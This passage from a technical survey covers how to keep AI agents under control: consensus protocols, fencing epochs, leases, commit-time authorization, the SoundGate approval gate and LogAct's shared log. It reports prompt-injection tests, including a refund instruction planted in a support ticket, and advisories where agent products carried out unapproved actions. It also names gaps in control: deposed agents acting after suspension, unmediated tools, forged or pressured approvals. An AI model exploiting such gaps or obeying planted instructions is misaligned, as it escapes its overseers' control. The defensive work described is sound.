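The supervisor could raise the epoch whenever the instructions change and issue the new number only with the new text. This would stop A from deploying 2.0, but it would also block some of A's requests that the change didn't affect. It works only for changes that pass through the supervisor, so the epoch stays the same if a manager withdraws an approval in a separate system.

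## Consensus: deciding which owner is current

Leases and fencing depend on a single supervisor to assign work. If that supervisor runs on one machine, a crash stops all reassignment, so a team may keep a second copy ready to take over. But the second copy can't distinguish a crash from a lost network connection. If it takes over while the first is still running, both assign the same work.

Suppose agent A stops responding and a network fault separates supervisors S1 and S2. Both have recorded that A holds the deployment task under epoch 7. S1 gives the task to agent B with epoch 8, and S2 gives it to agent C, also with epoch 8. Both supervisors tell the deployment service to refuse requests with an epoch below 8, so it accepts requests from both B and C. Fencing works only if no two owners of a task ever get the same epoch, and two supervisors that can't reach each other can't ensure that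 by themselves.

A consensus protocol solves this by making each assignment depend on the votes of several machines.

### Three votes out of five

*In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) describes Raft, a widely used consensus protocol. To manage task assignments, Raft could run on five machines that each store a copy of the assignment record. One of them, the leader, acts as the supervisor. An assignment takes effect, or commits, only when at least three of the five have stored it.

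Suppose M1 is the leader, and a network fault leaves M1 and M2 on one side and M3, M4 and M5 on the other.

1. M1 tries to give the task to B. M1 and M2 store the assignment, but M1 can't reach a third machine, so the assignment doesn't commit.
2. M3, M4 and M5 stop receiving M1's heartbeats. M3's timer runs out first, and M3 asks for votes. It gets three, including its own, and becomes leader.
3. M3 gives the task to C. Three machines store the assignment, and it commits.
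4. The network recovers. M1 learns of the new leader, steps down and replaces its unfinished assignment with M3's.

In a cluster of five machines, a candidate needs three votes to win an election. Any two groups of three share at least one machine, and each machine votes only once per election, so two candidates can't both win. Each machine saves its vote to disk before replying so that it doesn't vote again in the same election after a restart.

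Five machines can lose any two and keep working. Four can lose only one, the same number as three, and if the four are split into two pairs, neither pair can decide anything.

### Numbering the leaders

During the split, M1 has no evidence that another machine has replaced it. Raft handles this by giving each election a number, called a term. If M1 was the leader in term 4, M3 stands for election in term 5. Every message carries its sender's term. A machine that has seen term 5 rejects requests from term 4, and M1 steps down as soon as it sees the higher number.

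A term shows which supervisor is current, as an epoch shows which task owner is current. The two change independently, so an agent can keep its task and epoch while the supervisor role moves from one machine to another.

The new leader must also have a record of earlier assignments, or it might issue epoch 8 a second time. Raft ensures this by having each machine vote only for a candidate whose record is at least as up to date as its own. At least three machines hold each committed assignment, and a candidate needs three votes to win. A candidate that lacks an assignment would therefore need a vote from at least one machine that has it, and that machine would not vote for it.

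A program built on Raft can still misuse it in several ways:

- If M1 told B to start before the assignment committed, B and C could both be working under epoch 8.
- An assignment that hasn't committed may still do so later. If M1 crashes after copying it to one other machine, a later leader may finish the job. Whoever requested the assignment should look up the result before trying something else.
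- If someone asks M1 during the split who owns the task, its own copy may be out of date. M1 has to confirm with a majority that it is still the leader before it answers.

### What no protocol can guarantee

Fischer and colleagues proved that no protocol can always reach a decision when messages can take any length of time and one machine may crash. A protocol can still guarantee that it never reaches two conflicting decisions. Their proof starts with the machines in a state where either outcome is possible. They show that some order of steps and message deliveries can keep both outcomes possible forever, even though every message eventually arrives and every machine follows the protocol.

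In Raft, repeated split votes can have this effect. If M3 and M4 ask for votes at the same moment, each votes for itself, so neither can get the votes of all three machines on their side. The term ends without a leader, and the vote could split again in the next one. Raft makes each machine wait a random time before standing for election, for example between 150 and 300 milliseconds, so one usually asks well before the others. This makes a long run of split votes very unlikely, though still possible.

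Practical protocols also rely on a milder assumption about timing. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) introduced models that fall between fixed, known limits on delay and no limits. In one version, limits on message delay and on the relative speed of machines exist, but nobody knows them in advance. DISC's award citation, *The 2007 Edsger W. Dijkstra Prize in Distributed Computing*, credits the paper with helping to show that a system can stay safe at all times and make progress whenever conditions are stable.

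In Raft, slow messages and faulty clocks can leave the group without a leader, but they can't produce two leaders in the same term. If messages took longer than the usual time between crashes, for example, no candidate would stay up long enough to win an election. The next owner of a task would then have to wait, but the task would not end up with two owners, as it can with a badly timed lease.

### A deposed owner can still reach the sink

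Even if all five machines record B as the owner under epoch 8, agent A's late request goes to the deployment service, which has no copy of their record. The service will carry out the deployment unless someone has added an epoch check to it.

The machines in the group check terms themselves, so a deposed leader can't commit a change. If an agent only marked a task as done in the group's own record, the group could refuse a late update in the same way. If the agent changes anything outside that record, consensus supplies an epoch that belongs to only one owner, but the sink still has to check it.

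Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, includes a library that lets copies of a program choose a leader. The copies compete for a lease record, which Kubernetes normally keeps in etcd, a database that runs Raft. But the library's documentation, Kubernetes' *leaderelection* (2024), warns that the library does not guarantee a single active leader, which it calls fencing. The April 2025 version, Kubernetes' *package leaderelection*, keeps the warning.

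By default, a leader gives up after failing to renew its lease for 10 seconds, and another copy of the program may take over after 15 seconds without a renewal. If the leader's machine freezes for 20 seconds, a replacement may therefore have started by the time the old leader resumes and finishes whatever it was doing. Consensus keeps the lease record consistent throughout, but it can't stop the old leader from acting.

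The library can also release the lease early when a program shuts down. The documentation warns that all the work the lease protects must finish first, or two processes may act at once.

### One database or a voting group

A team can often prevent two supervisors from claiming the same authority without running a consensus protocol. Jarmak argues that a single durable database can hold the epochs of a modest fleet if it updates them in transactions. The record of who holds authority must survive the failure of the workers it governs.

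With one database, each supervisor asks it to change the owner and raise the epoch to 8 only if the epoch is still 7. The database carries out one of the two requests. The other supervisor finds that the epoch has already changed, and its agent never gets the task. If a network fault separates a supervisor from the database, that supervisor can't assign anything.

| Situation | One database | Five voting machines |
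|---|---|---|
| Two supervisors assign the same task | The first transaction succeeds and the second fails | Only a leader with a majority can commit an assignment |
| One machine fails | If it is the database, assignments stop until it returns | Assignments continue, perhaps after a short election |
| Three machines fail | Does not arise | Assignments stop |
| Each new assignment | One write | Copies on at least three machines |

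While the database is down, supervisors can't assign tasks, renew leases or raise epochs, so the outage delays work but doesn't create a second owner. Healthy agents have to stop when their leases end, so with 60-second leases a five-minute outage halts the whole fleet. If an agent crashes during the outage, its work stays unassigned. Sinks that store their own rejection floor can still check requests, but those that look up each epoch in the database must refuse them.

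Recovery can be more dangerous than the outage itself because the database may issue the same epoch twice. If an operator restores an old backup, or switches to a standby copy that missed the last few writes, the database may show epoch 7 for a task that already reached 8, and could then issue 8 again to a different agent. Before work resumes, the operator can prevent this by raising every epoch well past any number the lost records might have contained.

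When a database switches to a standby automatically, something has to decide which copy is current, which is the original problem again. The usual way to decide safely is by majority vote, so some databases run a consensus protocol internally.

Consensus is therefore worth the extra complexity when a fleet can't wait for someone to repair a database. If agents work for hours on each task and a few minutes' delay does little harm, a single well-maintained database is easier to run and understand. Both designs need the epoch check at the sink, so a team that has neither consensus nor the check should build the check first.

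### A consensus-governed runtime for high-performance computers

Raft assumes that machines fail by stopping. A machine under an attacker's control might vote for both candidates in an election. In a group of five, two majorities of three may share only that machine, so both candidates could win.

Protocols that tolerate such behaviour need larger quorums, the number of votes required for a decision. A preprint dated 27 October 2026, by Metere (2026), in *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents*, uses one of these protocols, Tendermint, to control agents and simulations on high-performance computers. A single command on these machines can commit thousands of hours of computing. The quorum for *n* coordinators is:

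q = n − ⌊(n − 1) / 3⌋

A quorum is three votes among four coordinators, four among five, and five among seven. Any two quorums of q members drawn from n coordinators share at least 2q − n members, so with five coordinators they share at least three.

The coordinators decide which processes may act. Each process, which may be an agent or one part of a simulation, runs inside a small guard program.

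1. The guard regularly sends the coordinators a heartbeat with a sequence number and the state of a hardware security device, which signs the message.
2. If the device reports no tampering, a coordinator proposes a lease. The coordinators reject a heartbeat whose number isn't higher than the last one used, so nobody can replay an old one to get a new lease.
3. The coordinators put the lease in a block, a batch of changes they vote on together. The lease starts to count once a quorum has signed the block.
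4. The guard counts the lease from the moment it sent the heartbeat and subtracts a safety margin, so the lease ends at the process before it ends at any coordinator.
5. If the lease lapses, the guard pauses the process, and resumes it if a new lease arrives. If the device reports tampering or the coordinators expel the process, the guard kills it.

A program can also request permission from its guard before a particular action. The guard always allows reversible actions. It allows an irreversible one, such as a call to an outside service, only if the process is still a member and holds a current lease, its device is clean, and the coordinators haven't halted. A process without a lease soon can't take reversible actions either, because the guard pauses it.

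Metere's "epoch" is a version number for the membership and the rules, not for the owners of a task. Changing either cancels all leases, and every process has to renew. In one run, about 28 processes shared a signing device limited to 20 signatures a second, and eight of them paused for about a second after such a change.

Metere tested the runtime with four coordinators and a simulation of 16 processes:

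| What happened to the coordinators | Result |
|---|---|
| One crashed | Blocks continued, and no process paused |
| Two crashed and restarted 14 seconds later | All 16 processes paused after 3.23 seconds, resumed 1.32 seconds after the restart and finished the job |
| Two signed conflicting blocks | No conflicting block took effect, and the group expelled both, with one of the two co-signing the block that expelled it |
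| Two withheld their votes from honest blocks | Blocks stopped, all 16 processes paused, and nobody was expelled |

In a separate test, 16 agents used a small version of the Gemma 4 model. When two coordinators crashed, all 16 agents and the simulations they had started paused within eight seconds. The agents sent no model requests during the pause, although one request already under way still completed. The runtime added about three seconds to the start of an ordinary simulation and did not measurably slow the computation.

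All the coordinators and processes in these tests ran on one computer. Consensus is mainly needed when network failures can cut machines off from each other, so the tests leave out much of the difficulty. Metere acknowledges this and says the next step is to test across many machines. The attacks also followed fixed scripts. Metere works for Enclawed, which supplies the security device.

None of the tests moves a task from one agent to another. The guard checks the lease every 100 milliseconds, beside the agent rather than at the sink. If a host suspended agent A together with its guard, A could send its deploy request after waking but before the next check. The guard also runs under the same user account as the job, so a process with that account's permissions can stop it.

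### Models that vote on an answer

In some multi-agent systems, several language models vote on an answer, and the designers may also call this consensus. Metere distinguishes such votes from agreement about who may act.

A vote among models is meant to find the best answer, but it can fail even when one model has it. Jarmak gives the example of five agents reviewing a code change. Three repeat the same shallow diagnosis, one finds a real timing bug and one reports something unrelated, so the shallow diagnosis wins. In an experiment by Bertalanič and colleagues that Jarmak cites, choosing the most popular answer scored up to 32.3 percentage points lower than taking a correct answer whenever any model had offered one.

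When machines vote on which agent owns a task, they only have to settle on one and keep to that choice. They do this with saved votes, numbered terms and a shared record. The agent they choose doesn't have to be the best one, since B and C may be equally able to deploy. If five models instead discuss who should deploy and three choose B, the result is a recommendation. A second discussion could choose C, and neither would give the deployment service an epoch to check. To make the recommendation binding, the supervisor still has to assign the task to B under a new epoch.

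## Checking approval and instructions at the moment of effect

Consensus and fencing can establish that agent A owns the deployment task, but an epoch check doesn't show whether the approval and instructions behind A's request are still current. While A was paused, the release manager may have withdrawn the approval, or the supervisor may have changed the instructions. A colleague may also have rewritten the script that A is about to run, so that the approval applies only to the old version.

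To catch these cases, the service has to compare the request with the approval and instructions as they stand when it acts.

### The gap between checking and acting

An approval can end after it is checked but before the action takes effect, just as a lease can lapse between A's check and its send. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use failure. Preventing it requires checking the approval and taking the action in a single atomic step.

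Santos-Grueiro tested several kinds of check on a ticket system whose approvals came from a separate service. An agent prepared a change to a ticket, and the approval then ended while the ticket stayed the same. He ran each combination 15 times and got the same result every time:

| Check | Approval ends before the check | Approval ends after the check |
|---|---|---|
| None | Change applied | Change applied |
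| Ticket version, compared atomically with the write | Change applied | Change applied |
| Approval and ticket, reread by the client | Refused | Change applied |
| Approval and ticket, reread at a later stage but not atomically | Refused | Change applied |

Although the version comparison correctly happens at the moment of the write, it doesn't check the approval. An agent can reread the approval first, but the approval could still change before the write.

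### Five conditions in one step

Santos-Grueiro's remedy is commit-time authorization. The sink applies an effect only if it finds a complete, current justification at that moment. A justification can have five parts, shown here for a deployment:

| Part | What the sink tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Someone entitled to approve this exact effect has done so, and the approval is still live | The release manager's approval of version 2.0 for production |
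| Premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | The deployment script has the same contents |
| Dependencies | Everything that had to finish first has finished | The security review is complete |
| Binding | The request matches what the approver approved | Same target, operation and contents |
| Eligibility | Nobody has cancelled or replaced this line of work | The run is still active |

Every policy must require a grant and a binding. The operator decides which other parts each kind of effect needs. To catch requests based on outdated instructions, the operator could make the instruction version a premise. A's request would then name version 1 while the supervisor's record showed version 2, so the sink would refuse the request even though A still owned the task.

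An effect may have several possible justifications, for example because two managers approved it separately. If *C* is the set of justifications offered, the rule is:

allow the effect only if there is a *J* in *C* that meets every required condition

One complete justification is enough, so if one manager withdraws, the other's approval can still carry the effect.

Santos-Grueiro built a program called CommitGate to apply the rule:

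1. A trusted adapter, written for each service, collects signed statements from whoever owns each fact. The agent can pass along the names of justifications but can't write or alter the statements.
2. CommitGate checks the signatures and looks for one justification that meets every condition.
3. If there is none, it refuses the effect and reports whether evidence was missing or had failed a test.
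4. If there is one, the sink tests the authority again in the same transaction as the write.

A sink that performs every test itself, in the same atomic step as the write, is just as safe without CommitGate, which then adds only earlier refusals and clearer error reports. In a trial on three small services, each method faced 12 authorized and 12 unauthorized effects. With no protection, all 12 unauthorized effects went through. Rechecking the resource just before the write still let nine through. The atomic sinks let none through, with or without CommitGate. Every method completed all 12 authorized effects.

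### Two approvals that each supply half the evidence

A sink can check every condition atomically and still get the answer wrong if it takes the evidence from different approvals. Santos-Grueiro gives this example of a change to a support ticket:

1. The ticket is at version 7 when an approver gives approval 3 for the change.
2. Someone edits the ticket, which moves to version 8.
3. An approver gives approval 4 for the same change at version 8.
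4. The approver revokes approval 4. Nobody revokes approval 3.

| | Is the approval live? | Was it given for the current version, 8? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No, for version 7 |
| Approval 4 | No | Yes |

A sink can wrongly apply the change if it checks separately for a live approval and for an approval of version 8. Approval 3 passes the first check, approval 4 passes the second, and both signatures are genuine. But approval 4, the only one given at version 8, has been withdrawn, and nobody who has seen version 8 currently approves of the change.

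The careless sink wrongly accepts a change when each condition is met by some justification, even if no single justification meets them all. Commit-time authorization requires one justification that meets every condition. To enforce this, each signed statement names the justification it belongs to, and the sink rejects any set of statements that name different justifications. If the approver reinstated approval 4, the change could go ahead on approval 4's own evidence.

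Santos-Grueiro calls this mistake evidence pooling. He constructed every case of it himself, so there is no evidence yet that it has happened in a real product.

### What the product advisories show

The evidence is better for simpler failures. He collected 17 security advisories (public notices of a flaw and its fix) for the agent products OpenClaw (13), Cursor (two) and Claude Code (two). In each, the product carried out an action that an approval or operator policy didn't cover.

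In five of the cases, something changed after the approval. In one, an OpenClaw user could approve a script by name, and the agent would still run it after someone had rewritten its contents. In another, a queued action still ran after the operator had tightened the policy.

In the other 12, nothing changed, but the product did something different from what the user had approved. Cursor showed users a command to approve but hid some of its arguments. OpenClaw let a permanent approval for one exact command cover the same program with other arguments. Claude Code could install the latest version of a plugin from a branch whose name matched the specific version the user had approved. Checking at the last moment wouldn't fix these flaws unless the check also compared the exact action with what the user had approved, which is why the rule includes a binding.

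Each vendor's fix checks one fact, usually when the command runs. For example, OpenClaw now compares the script with a copy taken at approval. Such fixes work for the reported case but leave other facts unchecked.

Santos-Grueiro set his selection rules before reading the advisories and left out four that were open to dispute. The collection shows that these flaws reached released products, but it can't show how common they are, especially since 13 of the 17 advisories come from one product.

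### When another service holds the approval

If a database stores both the approval and the ticket, it can check the approval and write the ticket in one transaction. Often, though, the approval is in a company's governance system and the resource is somewhere else, so no single transaction covers both.

Santos-Grueiro handles this with a reservation, a single-use permit that carries the approval's authority to the sink. The approval service checks that the approval is live, then issues the reservation for one exact effect on one version of the resource, with a short expiry time and a unique number. The sink checks the reservation and marks its number as used in the same transaction as the write. In the ticket test above, this method blocked the change in both columns.

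All the revocations in that test came before the approval service issued a reservation. A revocation that comes afterwards doesn't reach the sink, so the reservation stays usable until it expires, much like a lease. If its lifetime is τ and each service's clock is within ε of the true time, the sink can accept it for at most

τ + 2ε

after issue. The clock error counts twice because one clock can run ahead while the other runs behind.

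If clocks can be wrong by up to 0.05 seconds, a reservation with a 10-second lifetime can last 10 + 2 × 0.05 = 10.1 seconds. Suppose the approval service issues the reservation at a true time of 100.00 s. Its clock is 0.05 s fast and reads 100.05, so it sets the expiry at 110.05. The sink's clock is 0.05 s slow and reads 110.05 at a true time of 110.10 s. If the release manager revoked the approval at 101 s, the deployment could still happen 9.1 seconds later.

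This falls well short of immediate revocation, but it limits the damage a suspended agent can do. If agent A had obtained this reservation just before its host suspended it at 20 s, the reservation would have expired by about 30 s, and the deployment service would have refused A's request at 110 s.

A shorter reservation lifetime limits how long stale authority can be used, but it also causes more valid requests to expire before they arrive. The harness can wait to ask for a reservation until the model has finished composing the request, so the lifetime doesn't have to cover that time. In tests on cloud machines with 16 client processes, about 96% of writes to separate records succeeded with a lifetime of 100 milliseconds, and almost all succeeded with 300 milliseconds. When the 16 workers shared one process on a desktop computer, almost no writes succeeded with a lifetime of 100 milliseconds,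 because the process took too long to pass on each reservation. When all 16 workers tried to change the same record, only one succeeded, whatever the lifetime, because the first write changed the record's version.

The whole exchange typically took 47 to 57 milliseconds. CommitGate's check took only 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than a simpler program that checked the same evidence directly. Both times are small compared with a model call that takes seconds. The services in these tests were on one machine or in one data-centre zone, so a company whose approval service is on another continent would wait longer.

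### SoundGate: holding effects outside the framework

Commit-time authorization relies on a sink that can test evidence. SoundGate, which Khan built after finding that agent frameworks let effects past their own approval gates, requires less of the sink. It is a separate program, and each tool must get permission from it before acting.

Khan bases his case for a separate check on the three-way choice described earlier, in which a framework with parallel branches must serialize, leak or mediate. He assumes that branches in the same step can produce effects independently, and that an approval gate suspends only its own branch. An effect in a parallel branch then leaks unless something delays it until the approval decision. Either the framework's own scheduling serializes the branches with effects, making them wait for one another, or a component outside that schedule mediates by holding the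 effect.

The argument is a classification of the possible designs and doesn't show that the component has to be outside the framework. Khan accepts that a framework could have one built in, but he puts his outside so that an operator can protect several frameworks without waiting for each to change.

Each request to SoundGate names the run, an idempotency key for the effect, and whether the effect needs approval. SoundGate applies four rules in this order:

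1. **Fence on cancel:** if someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. **Remove duplicates:** if SoundGate has already released an effect with this run and key, refuse.
3. **Reject:** if a person has rejected the effect, refuse.
4. **Hold:** if the effect needs approval, hold it until a person decides. Otherwise, release it.

A hold applies to one effect, so other branches can keep reading and computing. SoundGate's duplicate rule needs keys that stay the same when a framework repeats a step. If the harness makes a new key for each attempt, SoundGate can't detect the repeat, and a customer's card may be charged twice.

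When Khan added SoundGate to the experiment in which 215 of 1,200 live-model runs had leaked an effect during an approval pause, none leaked. He also planted a refund instruction in a support ticket and gave the ticket to four models. The refund went through during the pause in 121 of 400 runs without SoundGate and in none with it. SoundGate also blocked the violations he had found in all six frameworks.

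These zeros mostly confirm that the program follows its rules, since the test harness sent every effect through it. The scripted reviewer also rejected the held actions, so a gate that refused everything would have scored just as well. A better test of usefulness is a set of 20 shop tasks from τ-bench in which the reviewer approved every change immediately. SoundGate released all 20 changes the agent submitted, adding a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each. Task scores differed between the gated and ungated runs in eight of the 20 tasks, with the gated run scoring higher in three and lower in five. Khan attributes the differences to randomness in the models, which is plausible because the gate refused nothing.

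SoundGate is slower when its decisions must survive a crash. A request takes about 0.05 milliseconds if the gate keeps its records only in memory, and typically 7 to 11 milliseconds if it saves each decision to disk before replying. Another version uses Raft to copy each decision among three processes. In Khan's tests, all three ran on one computer, and the median request took 21.5 milliseconds with a simulated network round trip of 10 milliseconds.

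He also checked the decision rules with formal proofs, which show that no sequence of requests to a mathematical model of the gate can release a rejected effect, release the same effect twice or release anything from a cancelled run. To connect the model to the real program, he ran 12 million random operations through both and found no disagreement. He used another tool to check small cases of the real program with two competing threads. The work exposed two bugs, one of which could have released an effect twice. The proofs don't cover the Raft version's consensus code or guarantee that anyone will ever decide about a held effect.

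SoundGate's checks also end when it releases an effect. It replies "release", and the tool then performs the effect. If the host suspends agent A's machine between the reply and the effect, A will still send its request at 110 s even if the supervisor cancels the run at 60 s. Khan acknowledges that SoundGate can't recall an effect it has released. SoundGate also doesn't record the facts behind an approval, so it would release an approved change to a ticket even if someone had edited the ticket since the approval.

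### Revocation before admission or before effect

Every design has a cutoff after which a revocation comes too late. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, the September preprint on tool calls that go out of date, offers two designs. In the simpler one, a revocation counts only if it comes before a gateway admits the call. In the stricter one, a final guard beside the service checks again immediately before the call takes effect.

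If the gateway admitted agent A's call at 20 s and the release manager revoked the permission at 65 s, the simpler version would deploy at 110 s and the stricter one would refuse. The designs in this section compare as follows:

| Design | A revocation or cancellation stops the effect if it comes before |
|---|---|
| SoundGate | SoundGate releases the effect |
| Gateway only | The gateway admits the call |
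| Gateway and final guard | The guard's last check |
| Commit-time authorization, one service | The write |
| Commit-time authorization, two services | The approval service issues the reservation |

The final guard added about 0.3 milliseconds at the median, so speed is a poor reason to leave it out. Like fencing, it is hard to install in front of services that other companies run.

The preprint focuses mainly on a change that neither the approver nor the agent would see. GitHub's tool server creates private repositories by default in version 1.4 but public ones in version 1.3. An agent can prepare a request under 1.4 and wait for approval, after which a machine running 1.3 carries it out and creates a public repository. A check that compares the request with the approved text still passes because the text hasn't changed.

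The proposed remedy, formation-consistent dispatch, records which version of the tool the agent was using when it formed the call. It may also record one replacement, if an analysis of the replacement's code shows that this particular call would stay within its approved effects. Later decisions can remove a version from the record but can't add one. If F is the set of versions recorded at the start, the set A(t) allowed at time t can only shrink:

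A(later) ⊆ A(earlier) ⊆ F

The researchers formed two kinds of call under version 1.4, retired that version and offered 1.3 as the replacement. One kind asked explicitly for a private repository and the other relied on the default. They tried each kind three times under four policies:

| Policy | Explicitly private calls completed | Default calls completed | Public repositories requested |
|---|---|---|---|
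| Only the original version may run the call | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Refuse the replacement for all calls | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Accept the replacement for all calls | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 |
| Judge each call separately | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |

Judging each call separately kept the safe work without asking for approval again, but it takes far more preparation because an expert has to describe in advance how each tool's code turns a request into an effect.

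### Rechecking only what has changed

A strict check can throw away good work when an irrelevant detail changes. *Matoi* (Wang, 2026), an October preprint that has not been peer reviewed, separates what an action would do from whether the agent may still do it, which a system might otherwise recheck together. An analysis of the action's effects can remain valid for a long time, but the system must check permission again every time.

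In Wang's example, an agent is about to refund $73 and notify an internal helpdesk. The current limit for a refund is $80.

| Change after the analysis | What the action would do | Whether the agent may do it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changes the dashboard's colour theme | The analysis still holds | Check the approval and the budget as usual |
| The refund becomes $50 | Analyse again | It may still fall within the approval |
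| The limit drops to $40 | The analysis still holds | Refuse the $73 refund |
| The notification would go to an unapproved outside address | Analyse again | Refuse |

A system can't treat a valid analysis as permission, because the agent is no longer allowed to make the refund after the limit changes, even though the refund would have the same effect as before.

Compared with rechecking everything on the same input, reuse cut total resource use by only 3.49% in a JavaScript version and 1.79% in a Python version. In each language, the results for five of the 12 groups of tasks were consistent with no saving. Wang also found that an ordinary cache in protected storage could use fewer resources. Separating the two questions therefore seems more useful than the saving. The separation doesn't solve the cutoff problem, because when a remote service performs the effect, a revocation can arrive after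 the system has committed to sending the request.

### What all of these checks assume

Like a fencing gateway, these checks need complete mediation, meaning that every tool call must pass through them. If a developer forgets to connect a tool to SoundGate, that tool keeps working without protection or warning. Khan supplies a program that searches code for such tools, but it misses calls determined only at run time. His stronger remedy uses the operating system to block a tool's process from every network address except the gate's. A forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time someone uses it.

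Blocking the network doesn't stop a tool from writing to a file that another program acts on, or from passing data through a local socket or shared memory. In Khan's test, a tool could use all three routes until he added a second set of restrictions, which blocked them all. These restrictions work only on Linux. They also stop a tool from reaching the mail server even after SoundGate has approved an e-mail, so a trusted program outside the restrictions has to send it.

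The operator also has to list every fact that matters, which may be the hardest assumption to meet. If the policy doesn't mention the script's contents, the sink will accept a rewritten script even if it performs all the other tests correctly. A release manager may also rely on something that no system records, such as the support team being at work that afternoon.

Listing too much causes needless refusals. Santos-Grueiro tried a policy that cancelled an approval whenever anything in the service changed. It refused all nine harmless cases in his test, while a policy limited to facts about the effect allowed all nine. Both policies refused all six harmful cases. An operator who starts with the broad policy will see the needless refusals and can narrow it, whereas an omission from a narrow policy may go unnoticed until an agent does something it shouldn't.

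Finally, the evidence that people and services supply has to be true. If an approval service signs a false statement that approval 3 applies to version 8, the sink will still accept the change to the ticket, because the statement has a valid signature and the right name. Santos-Grueiro's proofs assume that the evidence is true, but his prototype for separate services didn't fully guarantee this. In one set of tests, the prototype took the ticket version from what the agent had seen, which matched the approved version only because he had set up the tests that way. A real system would need to take the version from the approval service's record.

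Human approvals have the same limit. SoundGate requires a secret code with each decision and rejected the forged approvals Khan sent. But someone who steals the code, or pressures the reviewer into clicking "approve", can still produce an approval that SoundGate accepts.

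## Shared logs: recording an intended action before it runs

CommitGate and SoundGate check a request just before it takes effect. A log can also control actions if each action must have an entry at a valid position in the log before it runs. Most agent systems keep logs for other reasons, and those logs don't prevent stale actions.

### Three uses of a log

Suppose the deployment system in the running example keeps a log. It could serve three purposes:

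- **Audit record:** the harness writes down each action after taking it. If agent A wakes at 110 s and deploys the old version, the log gets an accurate entry about an unwanted deployment.
- **Recovery journal:** the harness saves each step so that an interrupted run can continue. The journal preserves A's work, including its outdated assignment.
- **Ordered record:** every component reads the same entries in the same order, and an action may run only if its entry is valid at that position. If B's takeover comes before A's deploy entry, the other components ignore A's entry.

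Only the ordered record can stop A's deployment, though one log can serve all three purposes.

Anthropic's Managed Agents service recovers sessions from an append-only log of every model call, tool call and result. A developer can reconstruct the whole run from this log. *L3M*, an October 2026 preprint, describes a stricter journal with a single writer. The journal saves what the agent has to do next, such as a model call, before the agent starts it. If the program dies at any point, it picks up the unfinished work the next time it reads the log. According to the preprint, this recovers only "the conversation."

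### Why an agent can't just replay its log

Databases and replicated services have long written to a log before acting. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026), an April preprint from Meta, explains why those systems' methods don't carry over directly to agents.

With write-ahead logging, a database saves a description of each change before making it. After a crash, it reads the log and either finishes or undoes whatever was incomplete. This works because database changes have a known form and can be reversed in a known way. An agent's action, however, may be a program the model has just written that e-mails customers and restarts servers. Nobody has defined how to undo such a program's effects.

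In state machine replication, several machines apply the same commands in the same order, each to its own copy of the data. A replacement machine can rebuild the data by replaying the log. But an agent acts on the outside world, and there is only one copy of that. A replacement agent that replayed A's log from the beginning would send every e-mail and run every deployment again. A team can't restore a snapshot of the outside world either, because other programs are using it.

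A language model can respond differently to the same input, so replaying a log that records only the inputs may not reproduce what the agent decided.

### From intention to result in LogAct

Balakrishnan and colleagues' system, LogAct, divides an agent into components that communicate through a shared log.

1. The driver sends the conversation to the model. It appends the model's response, along with an intention, which is the action the model wants to take.
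2. One or more voters read the intention, check it and append their votes. A voter can be a set of fixed rules or another language model.
3. The decider reads the votes and appends either a commit or an abort.
4. After a commit, the executor carries out the action and appends the result. The driver passes the result, or the news of an abort, to the model, and the cycle starts again.

The log service controls who may write each type of entry:

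| Entry | Who may write it | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Message | People and other agents | Driver |
| Model response | Driver | Driver, and voters that need it |
| Intention | Driver | Voters |
| Vote | Voters | Decider |
| Commit | Decider | Executor |
| Abort | Decider | Driver |
| Result | Executor | Driver |
| Policy | Administrators | Every component |

The executor runs code that a model wrote, so it is the component most likely to do something unexpected. It can't write votes or commits, so it can't approve its own actions. The voters and decider run on separate infrastructure, where the code it runs can't alter them. But if that code altered the executor itself, it could write false results to the log.

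An administrator can also set a policy that commits every intention without votes. The log then puts actions in order, but nobody reviews them. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks hidden in the data agents read, two voters cut the success rate of attacks on an older model from 48.2% to 1.4%. With the voters, the model completed 78.4% of ordinary tasks, down from 81.4%, and average task time rose from 6.7 to 12.2 seconds.

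A supervisor can message the agent by appending to the log. Like other notices, the message reaches the model only at the next model call, so "stop the deployment" could arrive after the executor has reported the deployment's result.

### A takeover decided by log position

Two deciders can safely run at once because both apply the same policy and reach the same decision, and the executor ignores the duplicate commit. But running two drivers is dangerous, since each would query the model for the next action and append its own intention. A new driver therefore starts by appending an entry that elects itself.

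Suppose driver B starts while driver A is still working:

1. B appends its election at about the same moment as A appends an intention.
2. The log puts B's election in slot 9 and A's intention in slot 10.
3. Every component that reads intentions reaches slot 9 first and learns that B is now the driver. It must then ignore slot 10, because A no longer had the right to write it.
4. When A reads slot 9, it shuts down.

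The rule works even if A doesn't know about the takeover when it writes, and it doesn't rely on clocks. The log still accepts A's late entry, so the protection depends on every reader following the rule. A decider that skipped the election entry could still commit the intention in slot 10.

If A's intention had been recorded in slot 9 and B's election in slot 10, the intention would have been valid, and the executor could have carried it out after B took over. B would have found the intention in the log, but LogAct has no entry type for withdrawing an intention after the decider has committed it.

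B can rebuild the conversation by loading a saved snapshot and replaying the later entries. This gives the same conversation every time because the log contains the model's responses, so B doesn't have to ask for them again.

In LogAct, each agent has its own log, and a takeover replaces one driver of that agent with another. To apply this when a task moves between agents, the supervisor would need to keep one log per task and have the new agent continue the previous agent's log. The log also has to survive failures. One version of LogAct keeps it in memory, where a crash erases it, and another keeps it in a local database that survives a restart but not the loss of the machine. The recovery design assumes a more durable log service, which may rely on majority agreement to decide the order of entries.

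### The executor can't be rebuilt by replay

The slot rule protects against a driver that writes too late, but not against an executor that has already read a valid commit. In the running example, A's executor would have read the commit before the suspension at 20 s. Even if B's election entered the log at 65 s, the executor would send the request at 110 s without rereading the log.

A new executor can't recover by repeating the committed actions, since some of them may already have taken effect. LogAct aims for at-most-once recovery, meaning that the system doesn't automatically repeat an action whose outcome is unknown:

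1. The new executor appends a special result entry to report that it has restarted.
2. The driver passes this to the model.
3. The model proposes actions to read the log and inspect the outside systems, and then to finish or undo the interrupted work.
4. Each proposal goes through the voters and the decider before the executor runs it.

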